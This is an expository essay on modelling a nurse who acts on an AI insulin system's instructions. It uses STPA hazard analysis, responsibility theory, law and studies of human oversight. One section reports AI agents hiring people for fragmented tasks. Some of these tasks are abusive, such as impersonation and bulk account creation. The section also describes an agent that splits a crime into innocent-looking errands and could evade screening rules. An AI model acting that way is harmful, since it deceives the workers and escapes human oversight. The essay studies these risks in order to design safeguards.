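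Drawing a person as an actuator or a controller does not establish who is responsible for an accident, though either choice can suggest an answer. In the actuator model, the AI system makes the only decision, so a reader naturally holds whoever built or bought it responsible. In the controller model, the nurse has a list of things the nurse must not do, which can look like a list of charges after an accident. An analyst could draw Ben as an actuator although he knew exactly what he was doing, or Anna as a controller although she could not have learned the truth from the chart.

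### Blame for the nearest person

An operator can take the blame for an accident they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off water to part of the cooling system, and the plant shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, so cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

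The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe that the maintenance workers were trying to fix. Even so, two weeks later the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures".

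Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects to explanations that stop there. An analyst using STPA would agree, because they would still have to explain the operators' UCA (switching off the pumps when the core needs water) with a loss scenario, which leads to the missing indicator and the people who designed the control room without it.

Elish's cases show that this kind of blame occurs, but not how often, and she gives a counterexample. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. After the machine delivered a dose, its screen could show that it had delivered none, so the technician gave another. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that investigators had months to trace the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public, and that the technicians could not have known about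 it except from patients who felt pain. A hospital could protect its nurses in a similar way by recording what the screen showed and finishing its investigation before naming a cause.

### How observers divide the blame

Experiments in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, suggest that people blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake. Participants considered fatal accidents involving cars with two drivers, one of whom could correct the other. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. An unsafe insulin rate usually involves mistakes by both a machine and a person, because the AI system chooses the wrong rate and the nurse sets it.

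People can also be judged unfavourably for rejecting an AI system's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a physician whose patient had come to harm. An AI system had recommended either a standard or an unusual dose, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the advice. When the advice was standard, participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, rejecting it and giving the standard dose did not improve their judgement to a comparable degree.

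In a later experiment with mock jurors, Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that they sided with the patient more often if an AI system had flagged the abnormality that a radiologist missed. Both experiments used short written cases, and a real jury would hear far more evidence. But if nurses expect courts to react this way, fear of a lawsuit adds to *k*, the personal downside of refusing in the earlier calculation.

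### Harm for which nobody seems to answer

The opposite worry is that nobody will be responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't.

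A learning machine can change its own rules after it leaves the factory, so the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the operator can't rely on the manual. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over some of the machine's actions to be held responsible for them, and calls this the responsibility gap. One of his examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in microscope images and sometimes diagnoses it in healthy people.

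Matthias argues in a footnote that having a human expert check each diagnosis and take responsibility for it would not solve the problem, because hospitals need the machine only where they have no expert. This does not quite fit the insulin system, which a hospital might buy to save nurses' time rather than to replace them. But if a nurse has no means to check the rate, the responsibility gap remains, even though the nurse appears to be responsible.

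Even if nobody could have predicted a particular instruction, someone decided to sell the system and someone else decided to use it on that ward. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings. A hospital can likewise be held responsible for installing an AI system when it knows that staff often chart feeds late. The responsibility gap is therefore narrower than it first appears.

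Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps and place Matthias's argument under the culpability gap, which concerns fair blame. In another, the active responsibility gap, the people involved are not sufficiently aware, able or motivated to prevent harm. STPA can help with this gap because it assigns someone to prevent each hazard before an accident happens, but it can't determine who is legally or morally to blame afterward.

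### The law's version of the actuator

English criminal law has long had a category, the "innocent agent", for a person who unknowingly carries out someone else's crime. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that the law treats such a person "as a puppet". Krook illustrates the principle with an old case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, even though his wife had given the child the apple.

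A person used as a puppet is much like an actuator, but legal guilt depends on what the person knew rather than their place in the chain of command. Saunders's wife would have been guilty if she had known about the poison, even though her actions would have been the same. An analyst can draw the diagram before anyone knows what a particular nurse will notice, whereas a court decides afterwards and can treat two nurses in the same job differently depending on what each knew.

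The principle also requires a guilty person behind the instruction. If a hacker altered the insulin system to kill a patient and the nurse unknowingly set the lethal rate, the hacker would be the murderer. If the AI system itself chose a bad rate, a deceived nurse would still be innocent, but there may be no guilty person, since the law does not treat software as capable of guilt.

After most medical accidents, the legal question is therefore likely to be whether someone was negligent, meaning that they failed to take reasonable care. Under English law, professionals are generally not negligent if they followed a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts, provided the practice is logically defensible. Krook applies this rule to AI developers, but it comes from a medical case and could also protect a nurse on a ward where carrying out the system's instructions is accepted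 practice. Following the instructions could then be legally safer for the nurse than checking them, unless the hospital makes checking part of that practice.

### People hired by AI agents for single tasks

Some people outside medical settings receive instructions from AI systems. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could hire people for jobs the agents can't do themselves. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 job listings public on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker.

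At least 99 of the listings arrived through channels meant for software. A person can use these channels too, so Mehta and Deshkumar looked for other signs of automation. One account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings gave workers an address for sending results that worked only on the computer that had posted the listing. These signs are good evidence of automated posting, but they don't show that an AI agent chose the goal, and the researchers say they can't rule out a human operator behind the accounts.

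Workers had even less information. The website labeled 300 of the 303 listings as coming from a human, including all 99 from the software channels. The descriptions gave the immediate task but not its purpose. In several, an automated system asked workers to phone an organization, such as a public library, and report its opening hours. Mehta and Deshkumar class these as reconnaissance, but they might equally have been for a harmless directory, and a worker could not have told the difference.

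The researchers also found plainly suspicious listings, such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to impersonate someone in job interviews. Their categories of abuse add up to 35 listings, but they counted 51 in a later test, so the share was between 12% and 17%. Few of the advertised places had been filled, so the study is evidence of what posters asked for rather than of what workers did.

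Krook considers how criminal law would treat these workers, whom he calls taskers. He imagines an AI agent that splits a crime into individually legal errands and gives each worker only one. His five scenarios range from an agent that breaks the law without its user's knowledge to a chain of agents instructing each other. In all of them, the worker's liability depends on what the worker knows. English law requires someone who helps with a crime to know its "essential matters". A worker who suspects the truth and avoids asking may still be guilty through wilful ignorance, but one who knows nothing is an innocent agent.

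In STPA terms, a worker who sees only one fragment can't have the process model that would reveal the hazard. The nurse can at least walk over and check the feeding pump. The worker who phones the library would need to know what the other workers are doing and who wants the results, and neither the task nor the website shows this.

Suppose one in 1,000 such phone calls serves a crime and nothing distinguishes it from the others. The worker's estimate of *p* is then 0.1% for every call. That is far below the 5% threshold in the earlier example, so a worker who follows the earlier rule for refusing would make every call, including the criminal one. If the possible harm were a hundred times greater, the threshold would fall to about 0.05%, and the same worker would refuse every call, including the 999 harmless ones. Selectivity is zero in both cases because even a careful worker has no way to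 tell the calls apart.

The engineers therefore have to put the constraint somewhere else. The website has access to every listing from an account, and the agent's developer can require a person to approve the hiring of workers for risky tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings, only one of them harmless. They had written the rules after classifying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially if posters tried to evade them. An agent could also spread its errands over several websites, and then no single website would have a record of the whole plan.

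Krook wants the law to go further. He expects courts to develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care with AI agents, so that someone who accepts a huge transfer without asking questions would be negligent. He also proposes strict liability, which needs no proof of fault, for risks that are common knowledge. The duty of care seems reasonable for tasks that look suspicious. Strict liability would be unfair to someone whose part of the task looked ordinary, and it would not prevent much harm, because the worker had no warning sign to act on. Krook notes that if the agent's user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible. In that case, strict liability would make the worker a moral crumple zone by law.

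### When a score counts as the decision

A dispute about credit raised the choice between the two models in European data protection law. SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it described its methods only broadly, citing trade secrets, and said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

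Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In case C-634/21 (CJEU, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether SCHUFA's score was itself such a decision or only preparation for the bank's decision. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22.

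The Court ruled that the score is itself a decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. It relied on the German court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. Another reason, given in a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, is that treating only the bank's act as the decision would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

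Like the actuator model, the ruling places the decision upstream of the person or organization that carries it out. The main evidence was a carry-out rate close to 100% for refusals. But a bank that examined every low score and found good reasons to agree would have the same rate as one that never looked. To tell them apart, an analyst would need the banks' selectivity, which requires knowing which scores were wrong. The Court did not need this because it was asking how much the score affected the applicant, not how well the banks judged the score.

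The court in the SCHUFA case also did not rule that a bank has no duties of its own. Similarly, an analyst can record an unsafe control action (UCA) for the AI system without deleting the nurse's. If nurses carry out nearly every instruction, a patient's lawyer might argue that the AI system's rate is the decision, whatever the hospital's policy on clinical judgement. The SCHUFA case does not settle that argument, because it concerned loans and a right to information, and compensation for an injury falls under other laws.

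### What the EU AI Act expects of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

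None of this applies yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk duties from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The later date would probably apply to an insulin system, because it is a medical device.

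These duties partly specify the nurse's box in the controller model. They would conflict with one requirement from the actuator analysis, that the pump reject any rate other than the instructed one, because a nurse who can't set a different rate can't override the output. The duties cover feedback less fully. A nurse could understand the system, know about automation bias and have full authority to refuse, yet still see only the chart that misled the AI system. The trial with trained physicians also suggests that awareness of the bias is a weak remedy on its own.

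### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people can't perform the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human overseer as a safeguard and blame that person when the algorithm causes harm.

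Green wants agencies to bear the burden of proof, but he does not conclude that they should remove the people. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval.

One reply is that oversight fails for reasons that designers can correct. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need enough power to change the outcome, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over their own behaviour, and the right intentions. A nurse with no independent view of the feed lacks suitable access to the facts, which a display next to the feeding pump might fix. This reply shows that good oversight is possible, but does not answer Green's complaint about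 organizations that claim to have it without checking these conditions.

Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing institutions to account for this. He also distinguishes overseers who can correct an AI system's decision, like the driver in the self-parking car, from those who must act for there to be a decision at all, like the nurse. This distinction matters for Green's argument because a nurse who does nothing at least prevents a new unsafe rate from taking effect, while an inattentive driver prevents nothing.

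Another difficulty, according to Krook, is that an AI agent may take hundreds of steps for each task, so having a person approve every step would greatly slow the work. Limiting approval to critical steps helps only if someone can recognize them beforehand, which can be hard because an email that looks ordinary may contain company secrets.

Green's criticism seems right about untested oversight, though the replies also seem right that testing could sometimes show that oversight works. His demand for evidence is easier to meet than it sounds, because the hospital could run the simulator test suggested earlier before using the system with patients. If the nurses carried out the unsafe instructions as readily as the safe ones, the hospital could no longer claim that they were a safeguard, and it would have little justification for blaming the next nurse who did the same.

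## Choosing between the two models, or using both

An analyst often has to decide how to model the nurse before the hospital has run any test, and sometimes before the AI system exists. The analyst can start with four conditions from control theory, which Leveson takes from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics. To control a process, a controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process, and a way to observe its state.

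She also explains how delays limit control. An actuator may respond slowly, the process may react slowly, and the sensors may take readings only at intervals. In the insulin loop, the slow process is the main difficulty. Insulin keeps working once it is in the body, so a nurse who discovers a mistake after setting the pump can't quickly undo it. The nurse has to find the mistake before setting the pump, so a fifth condition for a deferring person is having enough time to decide.

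### Five questions about the person

The table lists each condition as a question, with answers for the nurse and for the worker an AI agent hired to phone a library. The worker sees only that part of the task.

| Question | The nurse | The worker who phones the library |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: is the person trying to keep the process safe? | Yes, though the nurse may also want to clear a backlog | No, only to finish the call and get paid |
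| Action: can the person refuse, or do something else? | Yes, unless the pump rejects other rates or managers punish refusals | The worker can turn down the job, but the agent can hire someone else |
| Model: does the person know what would make the instruction unsafe? | Yes, the nurse knows what insulin does to an unfed patient | No, the worker doesn't know what the call is for |
| Observability: can the person find out whether that applies now? | Only by looking at the feeding pump | No |
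| Time: can the person find out before having to act? | It depends on the workload | More time would not help |

A nurse who has six patients, gets one instruction per patient per hour, and needs two minutes to check each instruction would spend 12 minutes of every hour checking. That may be possible on a quiet night but not during an emergency.

The worker can't control the agent's overall plan, so an analyst should draw the worker as an actuator in the control loop for that plan. The worker still controls smaller decisions, such as whether to keep pressing a librarian who doesn't want to answer.

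These questions work better when asked about one unsafe control action (UCA) at a time than about a whole job. A nurse who is about to set a rate above zero when glucose is below 4 can see the reading on the screen, and may well meet all five conditions. A nurse who is about to set a rate meant for a patient who is being fed, after the feed has stopped, can't see on the screen that it has stopped. The analyst can therefore count on the nurse to prevent the first UCA but not the second.

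Five good answers show that a person could control the process, but finding out whether the person does requires measurement. Many of Milgram's teachers knew that the learner was protesting and could have stopped giving shocks, but they continued.

### Why the compliance rate can't settle the choice

Suppose 1% of 10,000 instructions are unsafe. Nurses on Wards A and B carry out 95% of the safe instructions. Nurses on Ward A also carry out 95% of the unsafe ones, while those on Ward B carry out only 40%.

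| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instructions carried out, of 9,900 | 9,405 | 9,405 |
| Safe instructions withheld | 495 | 495 |
| Unsafe instructions carried out, of 100 | 95 | 40 |
| Share of all instructions carried out | 95.0% | 94.45% |
| Selectivity | 0 points | 55 points |

A manager who tracks only overall compliance would see almost no difference between the wards, although staff in Ward A carry out more than twice as many unsafe instructions. The small gap in compliance could equally come from 55 extra refusals of safe instructions, which would protect nobody. Selectivity shows the difference clearly because it compares the carry-out rates for safe and unsafe instructions instead of averaging them.

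Withholding the 495 safe instructions is a danger on both wards, since some of them would have lowered the insulin of a patient whose glucose was falling. The invented weights from earlier, 100 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 5 for withholding a safe one, give a rough idea of how much this matters. A cable from the AI system to the pump would carry out every instruction, for a total harm of 10,000. Ward A's total is higher, at 11,975, and Ward B's is lower, at 6,475. With these weights, nurses do better than a cable only if they stop at least 25 of the 100 unsafe instructions, a selectivity of about 20 points.

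But suppose 50 of the 495 were urgent reductions, and missing one was as harmful as carrying out an unsafe instruction. Ward B's total would then rise to 11,225, so its nurses would also do worse than the cable despite their good judgement. A hospital in that position has to reduce missed and delayed instructions as well, and the actuator model is useful for that.

Researchers who study AI advice make a similar distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments, separates measures of appropriate reliance from measures of mere reliance, which record how much people follow an AI system but not whether they were right to. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures of appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong at first switch to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right at first keep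 their answer when the advice is wrong. For these cases:

selectivity = relative AI reliance + relative self-reliance − 1

Neither measure covers people whose first answer already matched the advice, because nobody can tell whether they relied on it. These people still matter in a hazard analysis. For example, a patient gets 4 units per hour whether a nurse relied on the instruction or would have chosen that rate anyway. The carry-out rates therefore fit the safety question better, while the reliance measures help explain the result.

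Selectivity varies a good deal between tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who review requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond. The reviewers caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and they gained more from following its correct recommendations than they lost from following wrong ones. A reviewer can presumably compare a recommendation with the filing. A nurse who has only the chart is less able to check one, so a hospital shouldn't use a selectivity figure from another kind of work.

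### Measuring selectivity with planted errors

The hospital could wait for real unsafe instructions and count how many the nurses carried out. At one instruction an hour for each of six patients, a nurse gets 72 in a twelve-hour shift, and on average fewer than one of them is unsafe. That nurse would need about 14 shifts to receive ten unsafe instructions. If the nurse carried out four of the ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 70%. Someone would also have to establish afterwards which instructions had been unsafe, and the ones nurses carried out without visible harm are the hardest to find.

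Engineers who plant errors in a simulator know which instructions are unsafe, but they have trouble choosing how many errors to plant. If they put ten into a session of 50 instructions, a fifth of the instructions are wrong, and nurses will soon notice and check more carefully than they would on a ward where errors are rare. If the engineers keep to the real rate of 1%, half the sessions contain no error.

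A reasonable compromise is to test many nurses, each in a session of 50 instructions with one error. A hundred such sessions would give 100 observations at an error rate of 2%, enough to estimate the unsafe carry-out rate to within about 10 percentage points. The estimate would apply to the staff as a group and would be of very little use for judging any one nurse.

The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. A test full of obvious errors, such as 40 units per hour, would overstate selectivity. Suppose that 60 of Ward B's 100 unsafe instructions were tenfold errors and 40 came from uncharted feeds, and that the nurses stopped every tenfold error and none of the others. The average of 55 points would not show that the nurses offer no protection when a feed has stopped, so the hospital needs a separate figure for each kind of error.

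Engineers could also plant errors at real bedsides, using a pump that recognizes a test and keeps running at its current rate. This would measure nurses in their normal conditions, but if the pump failed to recognize a test, it could deliver the test rate to a patient. Nurses who knew about the tests might also start to assume that any strange instruction was harmless. A simulator seems the better choice unless its results are badly misleading.

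### Analysing the loop twice

The simplest way to combine the models is to do both analyses and keep every constraint. In the insulin example, the AI system has eight UCAs under either model. The controller model adds seven for the nurse, along with the scenarios that explain them. The actuator model adds a detailed search for lost, late and garbled instructions, which an analyst focused on the nurse's reasoning might skip.

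The extra work is modest for one nurse and one pump, but it grows quickly in a hospital where doctors, pharmacists and several AI systems all give instructions. The analyst also has to resolve contradictions, such as the earlier one about which rates the pump may reject. One reason to do both analyses early is that a contradiction costs much less to fix on paper than in a finished pump.

### Making refusal a command

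A nurse who leaves the pump alone may have missed the instruction, refused it, or gone to ask someone. The analyst can separate these by giving the nurse three further control actions:

| Control action | Unsafe to give when | Unsafe to withhold when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse: the AI system must withdraw the instruction | The instruction would have lowered the rate in time to keep glucose above 4 [low] | The instruction assumes a feed that has stopped [low] |
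| Query: a pharmacist must decide | Glucose will fall below 4 before the pharmacist answers [low] | The chart and the feeding pump disagree [low or high] |
| Hold: the pump must accept no increase | Glucose is above 10 and not coming down [high] | A colleague could carry out an increase that the nurse has queried [low] |

A nurse's refusal is feedback if it only goes into a log, but it is a control action if the AI system has to withdraw the instruction. In the second case, the nurse has authority over the AI system in this respect, and the diagram needs an arrow for a command from the nurse to the AI system. Drawing that arrow forces the designers to decide which kind of refusal they are offering. Adding this command makes the screen more complicated, and a tired nurse may press "hold" just to put off a decision.

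The Model Context Protocol, an open specification for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, already provides a partial model for such an interface. When a server requests information from a user, the user can accept, decline or cancel. Declining is an explicit refusal, after which the server might offer an alternative. Cancelling means dismissing the request without choosing, so the server might repeat the request later. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects AI agents to client software, has the same three responses.

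An insulin system could use this distinction by withdrawing a declined instruction and showing a cancelled one again. The Model Context Protocol also specifies that accepting a request to visit a web page means the user agreed to open the page, not that they finished what they went there to do. Similarly, a nurse who presses "Accept" before setting the pump has agreed to the instruction but not yet carried it out.

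The protocol is only a partial fit because it covers requests for information, not instructions to act in the physical world. A cancellation can also mean that a browser failed to load, so it is poor evidence of doubt. No response corresponds to "query". Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed specifications up to the end of August 2026 and found no general protocol for recruiting people, paying them and verifying arbitrary work that an AI agent gives them.

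An explicit "Decline" button makes refusal easier and leaves a record, but it does not help people recognize an unsafe instruction. Zhu and Cai call human involvement "a control channel with its own failure modes", and note that approval requests can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. A hospital that adds the button should therefore measure selectivity before and after. If nurses' refusals of safe and unsafe instructions rise in equal proportion, the button has only made them less likely to act on any instruction.

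### Switching models by mode

The nurse's answers to the five questions may change during a shift. The nurse has time to look at the feeding pump before every change when caring for one patient, but not when caring for six with an alarm sounding. The analyst can define a quiet mode, with the nurse drawn as a controller, and a busy mode, with the nurse drawn as an actuator and the pump enforcing a lower maximum rate.

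Each mode and each change between modes needs its own analysis. When a ward becomes busy, the nurse may stop checking several minutes before the pump applies its lower limit. During those minutes neither safeguard protects the patient, although the diagram shows both. The pump is safer if it applies the lower limit by default and lifts it only while a nurse confirms that they have checked the feed.

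Engineers might instead switch according to the AI system's confidence, so that the nurse decides only the doubtful cases. This saves attention, but people may not do well with those cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were given 122 questions on which an AI system had low confidence, and the AI system was wrong on 76 of them. One form of help that exposed people to the AI system's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI system was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. A hospital that has nurses decide only doubtful instructions therefore has to measure selectivity on those instructions. An AI system misled by a chart may also be quite confident, in which case the nurse would not be asked to decide.

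### Treating the nurse and the AI system as a team

Ordinary STPA lists each controller's UCAs separately. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, outline an extension for several controllers that share a process. The analyst looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, going through what each controller does or doesn't do in the same context. Suppose that the feed has stopped and the pump is still running at 4 units per hour:

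| AI system instructs a lower rate | Nurse lowers the rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safe, if the nurse acts in time |
| Yes | No | Low glucose |
| No | Yes | Safe, because the nurse acted without an instruction |
| No | No | Low glucose |

The last row is the most valuable. The earlier analysis has an entry for each half of it, but in separate tables, and nothing there prompts the analyst to ask whether one event could cause both. In this example, somebody stopping a feed without charting it can cause both.

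Kopeikin and colleagues describe nine features of teamwork that can help explain such combinations, including shared authority, transfers of authority, and "cognitive alignment", which concerns how well the controllers' process models match. Matching models are not enough, since the AI system and a nurse who has just read the chart have the same incorrect model of the feed.

The drawback is the number of combinations. If two controllers can each give two commands, the four yes-or-no choices produce 16 rows, plus 8 for the order in which commands start and stop. If three controllers can each give three commands, the yes-or-no rows alone number 2⁹, or 512. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search.

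In his 2024 doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied the full method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but it is one case, analysed by the method's own developer, and a second analysis by any method might have found something new.

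The four-row table is probably enough for a nurse who only receives instructions. The full method is worth using if the AI system can also set the pump itself. The nurse and the AI system might then each respond to a falling reading by halving the rate. Either reduction would be reasonable by itself, but together they would leave the patient with a quarter of the original dose, and glucose would later climb above 10.

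### Measured rates in a worst-case method

A critic could say that selectivity shouldn't be used in STPA, because the method assumes the worst case and selectivity is an average over many cases. Leveson and Thomas go further and say that failure probabilities assume failures are random events with a stable pattern, which isn't true of human behaviour. Milgram's widely varying results support their claim.

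This is a good argument against using Ward B's 40% as a forecast for another ward, or for the same ward a year later. But the analyst can still use selectivity to help engineers judge later whether a safeguard is adequate, without making such forecasts or removing any UCA from the list. The measurement is most useful when selectivity is low, which is a strong reason not to rely on the nurses. High selectivity shows only that they protected patients under the conditions of the test.

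If nobody has measured anything, the worst-case rule supports using both models. The analyst should list the nurse's UCAs to avoid overlooking them, and should design the AI system on the assumption that the nurse will prevent none of them.

### Counting the same accident twice

Another objection is that one accident now appears in two places. The AI system tells the nurse to set 4 units per hour, the nurse sets 4, and the analyst records one UCA for the instruction and another for the nurse's action. A reader might conclude that the system is twice as dangerous as it was in the actuator analysis.

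STPA uses the list of UCAs to derive constraints, not to add up a total risk. Each entry produces a constraint on a different controller, and meeting either constraint could have prevented the accident. If the two analyses share a loss scenario, such as the nurse missing a safe instruction, the analyst can write it once and refer to it from both.

Overestimating a safeguard would do more harm. Suppose a hospital knows that 1% of the AI system's instructions are unsafe, and that nurses in a training exercise missed 5% of obvious errors. Multiplying the two suggests that 5 unsafe instructions in 10,000 will reach patients. But if most real errors come from the chart, and nurses carry out 40% of all unsafe instructions, 40 in 10,000 will reach patients. The multiplication is valid only if the second figure is the share of the AI system's actual errors that nurses carry out.

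### What each choice commits the engineers to

If the nurse is to be a controller, the designers have to supply whatever the nurse lacks. Leveson and Thomas start from a responsibility, ask what the controller must know to meet it, and then look for feedback that could provide that knowledge. In their airliner example, the crew is responsible for disabling a faulty brake unit, so it must know that the unit is faulty, and the design has to include a fault signal. The same steps lead from the nurse's responsibility for unfed patients to a signal from the feeding pump. If the designers can't find feedback that could provide the necessary knowledge, they can't reasonably assign the responsibility.

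| Condition | To make the nurse a controller | To do without the nurse's control |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Judge nurses on patients' glucose, not on compliance | Give the duty to a named team that designs or runs the AI system |
| Action | Let the nurse refuse any instruction, and lower or stop the insulin at any time | Build a limit into the pump that the AI system can't raise |
| Model | Show what each instruction assumes, and teach nurses when the AI system tends to be wrong | Test the AI system in every context listed in its UCAs |
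| Observability | Show the feeding pump's own status beside the insulin pump | Give the AI system two independent signals about the feed, and a cautious rate to use when they disagree |
| Time | Limit the number of patients per nurse, and keep the pump at a safe rate during a check | Withdraw each instruction before it can become unsafe |

The right-hand column is more demanding than it looks. Ward B's nurses let 40 of 100 unsafe instructions through. If the hospital wants the same result from nurses who filter nothing and carry out 95% of all instructions, the AI system may give at most 42 unsafe instructions in 10,000. Its engineers would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.42% and show that the cut covers the errors that matter, including uncharted feeds. For the worker who phones the library, the agent's developer or the website that lists the job has to provide the corresponding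 guarantee.

A hospital doesn't have to choose one column for everything. It could rely on nurses to stop the insulin when a reading is below 4, because they can see the reading, and rely on a limit in the pump when a feed has stopped. In either column, it can't just assume that the nurse will notice a problem.

Some hazards may fit neither column. For example, the ward may be too busy for nurses to check the feed, and the feeding pumps may be too old to send a signal. The AI system should then give only rates that are safe whether or not the patient is being fed. Some fed patients would spend longer above 10 as a result, and clinicians would have to decide whether that was acceptable before the hospital switched the system on.
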